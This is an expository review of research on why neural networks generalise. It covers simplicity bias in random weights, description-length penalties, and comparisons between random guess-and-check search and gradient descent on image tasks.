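Suppose we want to approximate the average of 1,000 functions, all with γ = 4. Building a circuit for each would take 1,000 times as many gates as building one. Jacot instead chooses functions at random and builds many rough circuits, then adds fewer, finer circuits to correct them, and so on. Each level halves the error, so each circuit needs 16 times as many gates as one at the previous level. But the corrections are also smaller, so each level can use an eighth as many circuits as the one before. The number of gates therefore doubles from one level to the next,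 and the finest level accounts for about half the total.

The whole approximation needs only a constant times as many gates as one function, and the constant does not depend on how many functions we average. If γ is below 2, the rough levels use most of the gates instead, and the sampling takes more gates than the original functions did.

A set is convex if mixing any two of its members gives another member. Jacot's result means that, when γ is above 2, the functions within a given gate budget form an approximately convex set. A convex loss has no bad local minima over a convex set, because mixing a little of a better solution into any other lowers the loss. By contrast, the lookup-table model with κ above 2 had bad local minima.

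However, convexity applies to the functions, while gradient descent adjusts the weights. Jacot does not prove that training reaches a small circuit and leaves this to future work.

Jacot estimates that γ is about 18 for language models, based on how slowly they improve with more data. At that rate, halving the error would take about 262,000 times as many gates. The estimate is rough, partly because the formula behind it assumes squared error, while language models train with cross-entropy.

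### When training misses the simple solution

Both theorems describe the best possible weights. Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, tested whether training could find such weights when the loss strongly favoured them. They added the number of bits needed to describe a transformer's weights to the number needed to correct its predictions. They proved that, for large enough transformers, the lowest possible total is at most a constant number of bits above the best total for any program.

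The test task was parity, deciding whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. The experiment compared networks that started from random weights with one that started from weights constructed to follow the rule, then tested all of them on longer strings.

| Starting weights | Training objective | Bits for the weights | Training accuracy | Accuracy on longer strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
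| Random | Fit to data only | not measured | 100% | 56.4% |
| Random | Description length | 2,800,000 | 100% | 60.4% |
| Constructed | Description length | 870 | 100% | 100% |

The constructed solution had a description over 3,000 times shorter, but training from random weights did not find it. Shaw and colleagues saw the same failure in a smaller network. They suspect this happened partly because the code for the weights, which training also adjusts, settled on one broad cluster of values instead of several narrow ones. Gradient descent may therefore not find the simple solution even when that solution scores far better on the training objective.

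Abudy and colleagues asked instead whether a network would keep a perfect solution it already had. They used small recurrent networks, which apply the same weights at every step, to predict the next symbol in artificial languages. A genetic algorithm repeatedly mutated the networks and selected those with the best penalised scores.

One of the languages consisted of correctly matched parentheses, and the perfect network for it took 113 bits to describe. With a penalty on squared weights, the search moved to a network of 1,140 bits whose test loss was 10.7% above the optimum. With a penalty on description length, the search stayed at 113 bits, with a test loss within 0.1% of the optimum. When only the weights could change, the squared penalty led to a network of 408 bits with a test loss 1.2% above the optimum. Gradient descent also moved away from the perfect solutions, with or without a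 standard penalty.

Musat's theorem requires fixed-precision weights, whereas the weights here could be arbitrary fractions, so these results do not contradict it. They show that, outside the theorem's conditions, a penalty on the norm can lead to a more complicated network that overfits.

Penalising description length directly is difficult because gradient descent needs a loss that changes smoothly with the weights. *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning* (2024) plots several penalties around an optimal network and shows that the usual norms vary smoothly, while description length jumps irregularly. Gradient descent can therefore use norms, although they measure simplicity less accurately.

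### Random weights in looped networks

Musat investigated whether random weights in looped transformers give a prior similar to a program-length prior, and the results were mostly negative. A program-length prior gives a function a probability proportional to 2^(−K), where K is its program length in bits, so each extra bit halves the probability. If short programs need only small norms, we might expect randomly drawn small weights to produce mostly short programs, as this prior does.

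Musat considered larger and larger networks with every weight drawn independently from the same distribution. If the expected number of nonzero weights grows without limit, the probability of a small norm falls to zero. If the expected number stays finite, almost none of the networks output anything. To produce an output, a network needs an internal value with a nonzero incoming weight and a nonzero weight connecting it to the output control, which rarely happens when a few nonzero weights are scattered across a huge network. With an average of 100 nonzero weights among 10 million, Musat's proof bounds the probability of any output at 0.2%.

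A program-length prior gives every short program a fixed, positive probability, so networks that almost never produce an output cannot match it. Networks with many nonzero weights might still match it if large-norm networks often compute simple functions, but Musat leaves open whether they do.

A penalty on the norm also does not translate into a probability for each function. Roughly N^N functions need N minimal weights. If each extra weight made a function 1,000 times less likely, the total probability would still grow without limit once N passed 1,000, because the number of functions would rise faster than their individual probabilities fell.

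Bayesian learning averages over many settings of the weights, according to their prior probability and how well they fit the data, rather than relying on a single smallest-norm solution. *From SLT to AIT* (Bushnaq, 2025) derives an upper bound on its prediction error that also covers inputs unlike the training data.

Musat's negative result concerns looped networks that grow without limit. As Musat notes, earlier work on networks without loops found that random weights do favour simple functions.

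## What networks with random weights compute

Most of the evidence that random weights favour simple functions comes from tasks so small that researchers can list every possible input. In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) studied a network that takes seven binary digits and returns one. They drew its weights at random, recorded which function the untrained network computed, and repeated this many millions of times.

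With 128 possible inputs, there are 2¹²⁸ such functions, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. The network had two hidden layers of 40 ReLU neurons. A theorem in *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (2019) shows that this is wide enough to compute all of these functions. The network can therefore compute even the functions that rarely appear, but few weight settings do so. This matters because a model that can compute only some functions can seem to have a preference. *Do Quantum Neural Networks have Simplicity Bias?* (2024) found an artificial bias of this kind in models designed for quantum computers.

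### Counting the functions

Valle Pérez and colleagues estimated the prior over functions, P(f), as the share of random weight draws that computed each function f. In Bayesian statistics, a prior is a probability assigned before seeing any data.

If every function were equally likely, 100 million draws would almost certainly give 100 million different functions. Instead, some functions appeared again and again. When the researchers ranked the functions from most to least common, the probabilities closely followed

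P(f) = 1 / (88.7 × rank)

where 88.7 is the natural logarithm of the number of functions. By this formula, the most common function accounts for 1.1% of all draws, over 10³⁶ times its share if all functions were equally likely. Drawing the weights from other distributions barely changed the curve.

The fit is impressive because the formula has no adjustable numbers, but it could be tested only on common functions. Even the largest sample, 10 billion draws, is too small to measure probabilities far below one in a billion, and the formula's predicted probabilities span about 39 orders of magnitude. If the formula holds over that whole range, only about 16% of draws would give functions with a probability above one in 100 million, and most draws would give functions that are individually too rare to measure.

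### A stand-in for program length

The common functions looked simple, but testing this requires a measure of simplicity. Kolmogorov complexity is the natural choice, but no algorithm can calculate it for every function. Valle Pérez and colleagues instead used Lempel-Ziv complexity, a measure from data compression.

To apply it, they wrote each function as a string of its 128 answers, with the inputs in numerical order. For a function of two digits, the inputs are 00, 01, 10 and 11, so the string 0110 means "return 1 if the digits differ".

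The Lempel-Ziv method cuts the string into words, ending each word when it stops matching earlier parts of the string. The string 0101… splits into three words: 0, 1 and the rest, which only repeats what came before. The complexity is the number of words, averaged over reading the string forwards and backwards, times the base-2 logarithm of the string's length. For a string of 128 answers, that logarithm is 7, so 0101… has a complexity of 21. A string of all 0s or all 1s has a complexity of 7 by definition. The highest complexity in a sample of 100 million random strings was about 179.

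### The exponential bound

Valle Pérez and colleagues found that all the high-probability functions had low Lempel-Ziv complexity. They had expected this from an earlier mathematical result about functions that turn random inputs into outputs:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK + b)

Here K is the function's approximate complexity, and a and b depend on the network but not on the function. If a is 1, each extra unit of complexity halves the highest probability a function can have.

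As in data compression, functions that random weights compute often can be given short descriptions. Suppose random weights compute a certain function once in every 1,024 draws. At most 1,024 functions can be that common, so a 10-bit number can identify any one of them in a list. A program containing a description of the network could generate the list and look up the function by its number. The function's Kolmogorov complexity is therefore at most about 10 bits plus the length of the rest of the program, which is the same for every function, so a function that needs a much longer program cannot be that common.

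The bound limits how common complex functions can be, but it does not guarantee that simple functions are common. A network that computed every function with equal probability would also satisfy the bound. Valle Pérez and colleagues acknowledge that the argument does not prove a bias exists, so the evidence for one has to come from sampling random weights.

Some simple functions are rare. For inputs of five digits instead of seven, one such function returns 1 when the last two digits match, so its string is 1001 repeated eight times. It never appeared in 100 million draws from a network that Mingard and colleagues tested. When they trained such networks on 16 of the 32 possible inputs, the networks did not learn this function very well.

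### Why the spread over complexity is flat

Even if each simple function is much more probable than each complex one, simple functions need not be common overall, because complex functions are far more numerous. There are about 2^K functions of complexity K, so if each has a probability near 2^(−K), their total probability is about the same at every level of complexity.

A slightly weaker bias would give a very different result. Suppose P(f) is proportional to 2^(−αK), where α measures the strength of the bias. Functions of complexity 120 are about 10³⁰ times as numerous as functions of complexity 20.

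| α | Advantage of each simple function | Total probability of complex functions, relative to simple ones |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10³⁰ | Equal |
| 0.9 | 10²⁷ | 1,000 times as high |
| 0.5 | 10¹⁵ | 10¹⁵ times as high |
| 0 | None | 10³⁰ times as high |

With α at 0.9, each simple function is still about 10²⁷ times as likely as each complex one, but a random draw is 1,000 times as likely to give a complex function as a simple one.

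In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025 journal version), Mingard, Rees and colleagues found that the spread was nearly flat in networks with ten hidden layers and ordinary weight sizes.

Training data then rule out most of the complex functions. A function that is wrong on a fraction ε of all inputs fits m randomly chosen examples with probability about (1 − ε)^m. With 64 examples, this probability is 4% for a function that is wrong on one input in twenty, but about 5 × 10⁻²⁰ for one that is wrong on half of them. The remaining functions are mostly close to the target and tend to have a similar complexity. If random weights had produced complex functions far more often than simple ones, many complex functions could have fitted the data by luck.

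### How much volume guarantees

Valle Pérez and colleagues also used the prior to limit the error on new examples. Let P(U) be the total prior probability of all functions that fit the training data, or in other words the chance that random weights fit it. For a task with two possible labels and m training examples, a standard theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

−ln(1 − expected error) ≤ [ln(1/P(U)) + ln(2m/δ)] / (m − 1)

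With 1,000 training examples and δ = 0.05, the expected error is at most about 12% if random weights fit the labels with probability 10⁻⁵⁰. If that probability is 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, as it would be for typical random labels under a uniform prior over labelings, the bound rises to 51%, which is too high to be useful.

The guarantee applies to a learner that picks among the fitting functions in proportion to their prior probabilities. Valle Pérez and colleagues had to assume that gradient descent does roughly this. Simplicity helps only by making P(U) large when the data have a simple pattern, so the guarantee, like Musat's error bound, does not require it.

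### Weakening the bias on purpose

These experiments showed that the networks had a simplicity bias and generalised well on simple targets, but not that the bias caused the good generalisation. Some other property of the networks could have caused it, so to test this, Mingard and colleagues needed to change the strength of the bias while keeping the rest of the network the same.

They did so by replacing ReLU with tanh, which squashes every value into the range −1 to 1. They drew each layer's weights from a bell curve with standard deviation σ/√(layer width) and raised σ, the weight scale, from 1 to 8. Above a scale of about 1, a deep tanh network enters a chaotic regime, where small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer. Similar inputs then produce almost unrelated outputs, so the function has little pattern. In the limit of infinite depth, width and weight scale, the prior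 becomes uniform.

At a scale of 8, the network's distribution over functions was still far from uniform. Mingard and colleagues estimate that the simplest functions were about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function. Random draws still overwhelmingly gave complex functions, because this advantage was too small to offset the much greater number of complex functions.

The researchers then trained networks at both scales on 64 of the 128 inputs until the networks fitted all 64, and tested them on the rest. They used 1,000 random starts for each target function. They compared the networks with an unbiased learner, which picks uniformly among all the functions that fit the training data.

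| | Scale 1 | Scale 8 | Unbiased learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complexity of functions before training | Nearly flat spread | Mostly complex | Mostly complex |
| Functions found by training | Typically simpler than the target | Typically more complex than the target | Not trained |
| Error on simple targets | Lowest | Significantly higher | About 50% |
| Error on very complex targets | High | High | About 50% |

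The networks had the same number of layers and neurons and could compute the same functions, but the one with the weaker bias towards simple functions generalised worse on simple targets. The difference was smaller on complex targets, where this bias helps little. This is what we would expect if the prior caused the difference.

A further test showed why the unbiased learner fails. Mingard and colleagues made learners that discarded every function above a chosen complexity. They used 100 training inputs, which left 2²⁸ (about 268 million) ways to fill in the remaining answers, few enough to check every one. The error was lowest when the limit equalled the target's complexity. As they raised the limit beyond that, the unbiased learner's error grew roughly in proportion, while the scale-1 network's error hardly changed. Raising the limit only added complex functions to the unbiased learner's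 choices, and these soon outnumbered the simple ones.

Mingard and colleagues also predicted the complexity of the functions that training would find by combining the flat or skewed prior with the chance that functions of each complexity fit the training data. Most of the predicted averages differed detectably from the observed ones. But by a standard measure, the distance between the predicted and observed distributions was only about an eighth of the distance between the observed distributions for the two weight scales.

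### What else the weight scale changes

Raising the weight scale changes the prior and also starts training from larger weights, which can affect where training ends. ReLU networks offer a useful comparison because their prior barely depends on the weight scale. Without biases, scaling up all their weights changes the margins but not the answers. Their preference for simple functions therefore does not come from small weights, unlike the preference that weight decay creates.

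When Mingard and colleagues trained ReLU networks with cross-entropy loss, larger starting weights had little effect on generalisation, which supports their interpretation of the tanh results. With squared error, however, larger starting weights made ReLU networks generalise worse, although the prior had not changed. The researchers attribute this to squared error's targets of exactly +1 or −1, which lead networks with large starting weights to solutions whose margins are small relative to their weights. So although a weak prior can harm generalisation, poor generalisation after a change in weight scale does not always mean that the prior is weak.

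The pattern also appeared with images. Mingard and colleagues trained tanh networks on 1,000 images from MNIST and 5,000 from CIFAR-10. Larger weight scales and more layers, both of which make the network more chaotic, increased the error on new images. The difference between the networks shrank when the researchers replaced some of the MNIST labels with random ones, which made the target more complex.

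### Simple in which sense?

Lempel-Ziv complexity is only a rough substitute for program length. A program can always print a function's 128 answers by listing them, so the function's true complexity cannot be much above 128 bits, yet the Lempel-Ziv values go up to 179. Mingard and colleagues note that the measure stretches the top of the range. The cancellation between 2^K and 2^(−K) is therefore approximate, and "nearly flat" describes the result under this measure. The values also depend on listing the inputs in numerical order. Two other measures, the balance between 0s and 1s and the size of a short logical formula for the function, gave different curves but still showed a clear difference between the two weight scales.

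The balance between 0s and 1s accounts for part of the bias. Only one function outputs 0 for every input, while about 2.4 × 10³⁷ functions output 1 for exactly half of the inputs. But a single-layer network without biases is equally likely to output any number of 1s that it can produce, so nearly constant functions are far more common than they would be if every function were equally likely. *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* proves that this bias toward nearly constant functions grows with the number of ReLU layers when the layers are infinitely wide.

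The earlier work also found a preference for simple functions among those with the same number of 1s. For example, among functions that output 1 for exactly half the inputs, 0101… was much more common than average. A preference for outputting 0 for every input would be of little use by itself, since most tasks require a different rule.

A function with a short program can still be hard for a network to learn from few examples. Parity, which is whether the number of 1s in the input is odd or even, takes only a line of code to compute, but changing any input digit changes the answer. With five digits and 16 training examples, the scale-1 network did worse than random guessing. With seven digits and 100 training examples, it generalised well, so more data can overcome this difficulty.

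Other architectures may have a different bias or none. *Neural Redshift* (2024) measured three properties of untrained networks' outputs: how rapidly they vary, the order of the polynomials needed to describe them, and how well they compress. It found that the bias depends on common components such as ReLU neurons, layer normalisation and connections that skip layers. Only ReLU networks kept the bias at every depth and weight size. Other activation functions made it adjustable, and one way of parametrising the network removed it.

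*Neural Redshift* also reports that adjusting the bias can help networks learn complex functions, such as modular arithmetic. Modular addition has a very short program, but it is complex in the sense that its answers vary rapidly as the numbers change. A prior that favours slowly varying functions would not explain why networks eventually learn it, even though weight decay might favour the circuit that computes it. Musat's result for ever-larger looped networks is another reason not to equate the prior from random weights with one based on program length.

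### No prior suits every target

Averaged over all 2¹²⁸ possible targets, every learner gets half of the unseen answers wrong, because each target that makes a prediction right can be paired with one that has the same training answers but the opposite answer on that test input. A preference for simplicity cannot change this average, so a network that does better than guessing on simple targets must do worse than guessing on some others.

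A bias toward simple functions can increase error on the other functions very little, because simple functions are so rare. Fewer than one in a million of the 2¹²⁸ functions have a description shorter than 108 bits. A learner could predict all of those perfectly while its average error on the rest rose by less than 0.0001 percentage points. So the bias is reasonable for anyone who expects the target to have even a modest amount of structure, but it doesn't justify that expectation.

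Mingard and colleagues argue that real datasets do have such structure. They cite estimates that MNIST images, with 784 pixels, vary in only about 15 independent ways, and CIFAR-10 images, with 3,072 pixel values, in about 35. These estimates describe the images rather than the rule that labels them, so they are only indirect evidence that the rule is simple.

### From seven digits to images and language

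Researchers cannot count functions this way for realistic tasks. Even 1,000 images with two possible labels allow 2¹⁰⁰⁰ labellings, so random draws would almost never produce an ordinary labelling twice. Valle Pérez and colleagues instead drew random weights for a four-layer image network, applied it to 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and estimated the probability of each labelling using an approximation based on infinitely wide networks. More probable labellings were simpler, measured by how few images were close to an input that the network would label differently.

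This extends the result beyond seven digits, but it relies on another substitute for complexity and on approximate probabilities. Mingard and colleagues could not calculate the chance of fitting the data for their image networks either, so they argue from the resemblance to the smaller experiments. In their experiments with 128-digit inputs and up to 16,384 training examples, networks with small weight scales learned to copy the first digit, but the more complex functions were impossible to learn from that much data.

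Direct evidence about language is more limited. *Neural Redshift* found that transformers with random weights produce sequences of low complexity, and that this also depends on the architecture. This result describes transformers before training, but a language model's abilities depend heavily on the internal features it learns. The infinitely wide networks used in these calculations do not learn features. Mingard and colleagues therefore offer the prior to explain why large networks generalise at all, not why some generalise better than others. They suspect that much recent progress in models such as GPT-4 comes from biases that training adds.

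## Replacing gradient descent with random search

The bias of random weights explains trained networks only if training reaches roughly the solutions that random weights favour. Researchers can test this by searching for a network that fits the data without using gradient descent. If it generalises as well as a network trained with gradient descent, the choice of optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the weights) matters little once a network fits its data.

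In an early test, *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* trained the same image network with 11 gradient-based methods and two others. All 13 generalised far better than a linear model, and the paper attributes this largely to the geometry of the loss rather than the choice of optimiser. But optimisers that improve the weights step by step could share a bias, so a cleaner comparison needs a method that takes no steps.

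### Guess-and-check

Guess-and-check is such a method:

1. Draw every weight at random from a fixed distribution, the prior.
2. Run the network on the training data.
3. Keep the network if it gets every example right. Otherwise, discard it and start again.

Each draw is independent, so the chance of selecting a solution depends only on its volume under the prior. In Bayesian terms, the accepted network is a sample from the posterior, which is the prior restricted to weights that fit the training data.

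*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) states the volume hypothesis precisely as the claim that, under the posterior, weights that generalise well have a much higher total probability than weights that do not. Pakman and colleagues regard the hypothesis as a consequence of simplicity bias rather than a rival explanation, because whether a solution generalises depends on the target as well as the network.

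The drawback of random search is the number of draws it needs. If a randomly drawn network were equally likely to produce any labelling of 32 two-class examples, one draw in 4.3 billion would fit the correct labels. Real networks favour some labellings, but the number of draws needed still grows roughly exponentially with the amount of data.

### Why guessing can generalise

The chance that a network found by guessing fits its training data by luck depends on the number of guesses. Suppose random weights compute the target rule with probability 2⁻³⁰, about one in a billion. A network that computes the rule always fits the training data, so the search needs at most about 2³⁰ guesses on average. The guesses do not depend on the training data, so we can treat them as a list of 2³⁰ hypotheses written down in advance.

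A network with error ε passes N random examples with probability (1 − ε)^N, which is at most e^(−εN). With H networks on the list, the probability that any network this bad passes is at most H × e^(−εN). Setting this equal to a tolerated failure rate δ and rearranging gives

ε = [ln H + ln(1/δ)] / N

For 2³⁰ hypotheses, 300 examples and 95% confidence, the bound is (20.8 + 3.0)/300, or 7.9%. The number of weights does not appear in the formula. If the rule were a thousand times rarer, the bound would rise only to 10.2%.

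This calculation ignores that the search may take longer than average. *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* (Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues, 2024) proves a version that allows for this, and with the same numbers the theorem gives 10.6%.

A large network might compute a simple rule fairly often because many different settings of its weights can produce that rule. Suppose a network has 10 inputs, 20 hidden neurons and one output, each of its 220 weights is −1, 0 or 1, and a network with only two hidden neurons can compute the target. The larger network can copy the smaller one by matching its 20 incoming and two outgoing weights, and setting the other 18 outgoing weights to zero. The remaining 180 weights can then take any of the three values, because they feed neurons that do not affect the output.

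So only 40 weights have to be right, which has a probability of 3⁻⁴⁰ (about 10⁻¹⁹). If every weight had to match, the probability would be 3⁻²²⁰ (about 10⁻¹⁰⁵). By Buzaglo and colleagues' theorem, 550 examples are enough to keep the error below 10% with 95% confidence. A bound that counted every setting of the large network's weights would require about 2,400 examples. The guarantee is useful only if a small enough network can compute the target, and it doesn't cover gradient descent.

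### Comparing the functions found

In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) examined whether SGD finds each function about as often as random sampling would. They trained networks with two hidden layers of 1,024 ReLU neurons to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones, using 10,000 MNIST images. They identified each trained network by its answers on 100 test images, which allow about 10³⁰ combinations, and counted how often each combination appeared in a million runs.

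Guess-and-check could not fit 10,000 images, so they estimated the posterior with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that matches random networks exactly when their layers are infinitely wide. The same few tens of combinations made up 90% of the outcomes under both SGD and the estimated posterior, and their probabilities typically agreed to within a factor of ten. The average error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the posterior.

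The agreement is less surprising than it may seem given the 10³⁰ possibilities. Mingard and colleagues found that some test images were much harder than others, and that errors on different images were roughly independent. Two methods that tend to get the same images wrong will therefore give similar probabilities to whole combinations of answers, even if they select solutions differently.

The match also depended on the data. It became closer as the training set grew from 1,000 to 20,000 images, and much weaker when Mingard and colleagues randomised 20% of the training labels. With the randomised labels, the average error was 13.4% for trained networks and 5.8% for the posterior. Combinations that both methods found made up 99.3% of the posterior but only 24.3% of the training outcomes. Random labels make differences in volume smaller, and Mingard and colleagues suggest that volume predicts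 the result of training only when those differences are large enough to outweigh everything else that affects the result.

Most of these runs stopped as soon as training accuracy reached 100%, which left little time for the slow growth in margin that Soudry and colleagues describe. Training settings still affected the error. With Adam, increasing the batch size from 32 to 512 raised it from 1.13% to 2.67%. Both errors are far below the 50% expected from guessing, so Mingard and colleagues treat volume as the main influence and the optimiser as a correction to it.

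### A dispute over small training sets

Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Landscapes are all you need*, compared SGD with guess-and-check, which draws each weight uniformly between −1 and 1. They used LeNet, a small image network with over 10,000 weights, and between 2 and 32 training images from two classes of MNIST or CIFAR-10. Bad solutions existed, since the network could fit its training images while misclassifying all 10,000 test images. Guess-and-check still generalised about as well as SGD.

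That result came from comparing networks with similar training loss, after rescaling each layer's weights to a standard size. Chiang and colleagues acknowledge that SGD would do much better if the networks weren't matched by loss, because guess-and-check mostly finds networks with higher loss. But the volume hypothesis is about the typical network that fits the data, not the unusual ones that match SGD's loss. For larger datasets, they used random searches that make small changes to an existing network. The resulting networks also generalised about as well as those trained with SGD, but Chiang and colleagues note that this is not direct evidence about volume.

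*Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (Peleg and Hein, 2024) identifies another problem. Starting weights drawn from −1 to 1 are unusually large for SGD. They produce large logits, so once the network fits its data, almost no loss remains to drive training and the margins stay small. Guess-and-check avoids this problem because the scale of these networks' weights does not affect their answers.

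Peleg and Hein trained 2,000 networks to distinguish 0 from 7 using 16 images. With the large starting weights, SGD averaged 83.6% accuracy on new images and guess-and-check averaged 82.8%. With standard starting weights, SGD reached 96.3%, while guess-and-check stayed about the same. So a typical network that fit the training images did far better than chance, but SGD with standard starting weights made less than a quarter as many errors.

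Peleg and Hein also started SGD from networks that guess-and-check had already found. These networks already fitted all the training images, yet further training improved their test accuracy in almost every case. They ended up about as accurate as networks trained from ordinary starting weights. This is good evidence for a bias in SGD, because the architecture, the data and the starting solution are the same in the comparison.

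Widening the layers improved SGD but barely changed guess-and-check's accuracy or its chance of fitting the data. Adding layers made guess-and-check worse and either harmed SGD or didn't affect it. Peleg and Hein therefore attribute the benefit of width to SGD and the harm from depth to the architecture. Their training sets had at most 32 images, however, and they do not claim that depth is harmful when data are plentiful.

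### Counting solutions instead of guessing

Pakman and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Yang and others that reached the opposite conclusion with larger datasets. Yang's group used methods from molecular dynamics to estimate how much of weight space has each combination of training loss and test performance. At low training loss, the largest share of the space often performed at least as well as carefully tuned SGD. In one of their examples, the effect disappeared once the network was wide enough.

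Since the two studies used very different amounts of data, Pakman and colleagues chose sizes in between, training on 30, 300 or 600 images from all ten classes of MNIST or Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of clothing pictures. Every weight was either −1 or 1, so they could measure volume by counting networks. Their base network had 75,958 weights, which allow 2⁷⁵⁹⁵⁸ settings. A second network had an extra layer, and a third had twice as many hidden neurons.

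They estimated the counts by Wang-Landau sampling, a method from statistical physics. It sorts networks into cells, each defined by a training accuracy and a narrow range of test accuracy, then walks at random between them. Suppose one cell contains 1,000 times as many networks as another. An ordinary random walk would spend about 1,000 times as long in the larger cell. If the walk instead favours each cell in inverse proportion to its count, it spends equal time in both. The method adjusts its estimates of the counts until the visits even out:

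1. Start with the same estimated count for every cell.
2. Flip a few randomly chosen weights (typically three to nine) and measure the new network's training and test accuracy.
3. Accept the change with probability equal to the old cell's estimated count divided by the new cell's, or always if that ratio is above 1.
4. Multiply the estimate for the current cell by a factor, initially 2.718, which makes the walk less likely to return there.
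5. When the walk has visited all the cells about equally often, replace the factor with its square root, reset the record of visits and continue.

The adjustments become finer with each round, and the researchers stopped when the factor was within about 0.001% of 1. The final estimates give the relative sizes of the cells. To save time, the walks covered only networks with at most five training errors and with test accuracy in a ten-point range around the largest count. Several walks ran in parallel over overlapping ranges and sometimes exchanged networks. The longest calculation still took 645 hours.

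Among networks that fitted every training image, the number at each test accuracy fell rapidly on either side of a peak. A network drawn at random from these would therefore almost certainly have a test accuracy near the peak. Pakman and colleagues use the peak as the accuracy of random sampling, and compared it with the accuracies of full-batch gradient descent and SGD. Both used a version of Adam adapted to binary weights. Each cell below gives the test accuracy of random sampling, gradient descent and SGD, in that order.

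| Network | 30 examples (%) | 300 examples (%) | 600 examples (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, base | 28.5 / 58.7 / 55.9 | 66.6 / 83.2 / 78.3 | 75.0 / 88.5 / 81.7 |
| MNIST, deeper | 29.5 / 55.2 / 46.2 | 70.5 / 78.8 / 77.0 | 72.9 / 85.5 / 80.0 |
| MNIST, wider | 30.9 / 59.5 / 58.0 | 68.7 / 84.1 / 83.6 | 77.1 / 89.0 / 87.3 |
| Fashion-MNIST, base | 31.7 / 58.8 / 56.3 | 62.1 / 76.5 / 69.4 | 67.3 / 76.4 / 75.7 |
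| Fashion-MNIST, deeper | 32.4 / 53.6 / 49.9 | 61.5 / 72.8 / 67.6 | 65.6 / 71.0 / 72.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST, wider | 33.4 / 61.2 / 59.0 | 62.0 / 77.5 / 76.9 | 68.1 / 79.6 / 79.8 |

The average advantage of the two gradient methods across all comparisons fell from 25 percentage points with 30 examples to 12 with 300 and just under 10 with 600. The smallest advantage in any comparison was 5.4 points. The advantage grew between 300 and 600 examples in 4 of the 12 comparisons, but results varied enough between training runs that these increases could be noise.

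### Does more data settle the dispute?

Pakman and colleagues suggest that the earlier studies disagreed because they used different amounts of data. With few examples, the networks that fit the training data vary widely in test accuracy, and gradient methods find unusually accurate ones. With more examples, the fitting networks have more similar test accuracies, which are closer to what gradient methods achieve. The peaks in the counts became sharper as the training set grew, which supports this explanation. The results of Mingard and colleagues are also consistent with it, with a difference of only 0.27 percentage points at 10,000 images.

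Gradient descent's accuracy lead over random sampling shrank on both datasets as the amount of data grew. But if both methods approach perfect accuracy, the gap in percentage points has to shrink, even if one method always makes twice as many errors. The ratio of errors rose on MNIST, where random sampling made 1.6 to 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent with 30 examples and 1.9 to 2.2 times as many with 600. On Fashion-MNIST, the ratio fell for all three networks.

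The reconciliation also relies on comparing studies that differed in more than the amount of data. Peleg and Hein used ordinary weights and two classes, while Pakman and colleagues used binary weights and ten classes. No experiment has followed the same network from 30 examples up to the dataset sizes where volume seems to be enough.

### Width and depth in a solvable case

Alexander and colleagues proved results about network size for the simpler problem of recovering a hidden matrix (a grid of numbers) from weighted sums of its entries. In their experiments, the matrix had 25 entries and the learner was given 15 sums, so infinitely many matrices fitted. The hidden matrix had rank one, meaning every row is a multiple of the same row. The network's estimate of it is the product of several weight matrices. More matrices make the network deeper, and larger inner dimensions make it wider. Some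 versions also apply a function such as tanh between multiplications.

Their first theorem is that guess-and-check gets worse as the network gets wider, and in the limit does no better than a single random draw that ignores the training data. Each entry of the estimated matrix is a total over many hidden neurons, so in a very wide network the entries behave like independent draws from a bell curve. Fitting the 15 known sums then gives no information about the directions those sums do not cover. For weights drawn from a bell curve, any benefit from fitting the data shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the width.

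The theorem covers tanh and linear networks but not ReLU networks, because it requires an activation whose output changes sign when its input does. It also fixes in advance how closely the network must fit the data, so it leaves open whether guess-and-check would generalise under a stricter requirement. An earlier theorem shows that gradient descent recovers the target in linear networks with two weight matrices, provided that the starting weights are very small and the measurements roughly preserve the size of low-rank matrices. Alexander and colleagues believe that together these results give the first proof that guess-and-check can generalise worse than gradient descent.

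The second theorem shows that guess-and-check gets better with depth. Each random matrix stretches some directions more than others, and these differences compound across layers. If every layer stretches one direction 1.5 times as much as another, ten layers stretch it about 58 times as much. A product of many such matrices is therefore close to rank one. Since the target also has rank one, nearly all the random products that fit the measurements are close to it, and the chance of a bad solution falls as one over the depth.

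This theorem has narrower assumptions. The network must be linear, its weights must be drawn from a normal distribution, and the product of its weight matrices must be rescaled to a fixed size. The target must have rank one, which is the structure that deep products favour. Neither theorem gives the constants needed to calculate how wide or deep a particular network must be. In the experiments, both trends also appeared with leaky ReLU, a variant of ReLU that the theorems do not cover.

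The image experiments do not show the same trends. Width made little difference to random solutions in Peleg and Hein's experiments and slightly improved most of those that Pakman and colleagues counted. Depth harmed random solutions in the first study and had mixed effects in the second. The results for width may differ because the inputs in the matrix problem have nothing in common with one another. Each column of the matrix is the network's output for a separate input, and a very wide random network does not tend to give unrelated inputs similar outputs. Two pictures of a 7 do have something in common, so even an infinitely wide network tends to give them similar outputs. That is why Mingard and colleagues' posterior, which assumes infinite width, could still reach an error of 1.61%.

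### What is left for the optimiser

Gradient descent is still necessary in practice because random search is far too slow. Counting solutions for 600 small images took hundreds of hours, and guess-and-check becomes impractical with far fewer images.

SGD also selects better solutions than the typical one, at least with little data, most likely because their margins are larger. The margin is how far an image must change before the network's answer changes. In Peleg and Hein's experiments, SGD found solutions with larger margins than random ones, and this advantage grew with width. Random solutions gained little from extra width. If that held for larger datasets, some of the benefit of making networks wider would come from the optimiser rather than from the volume of good solutions.

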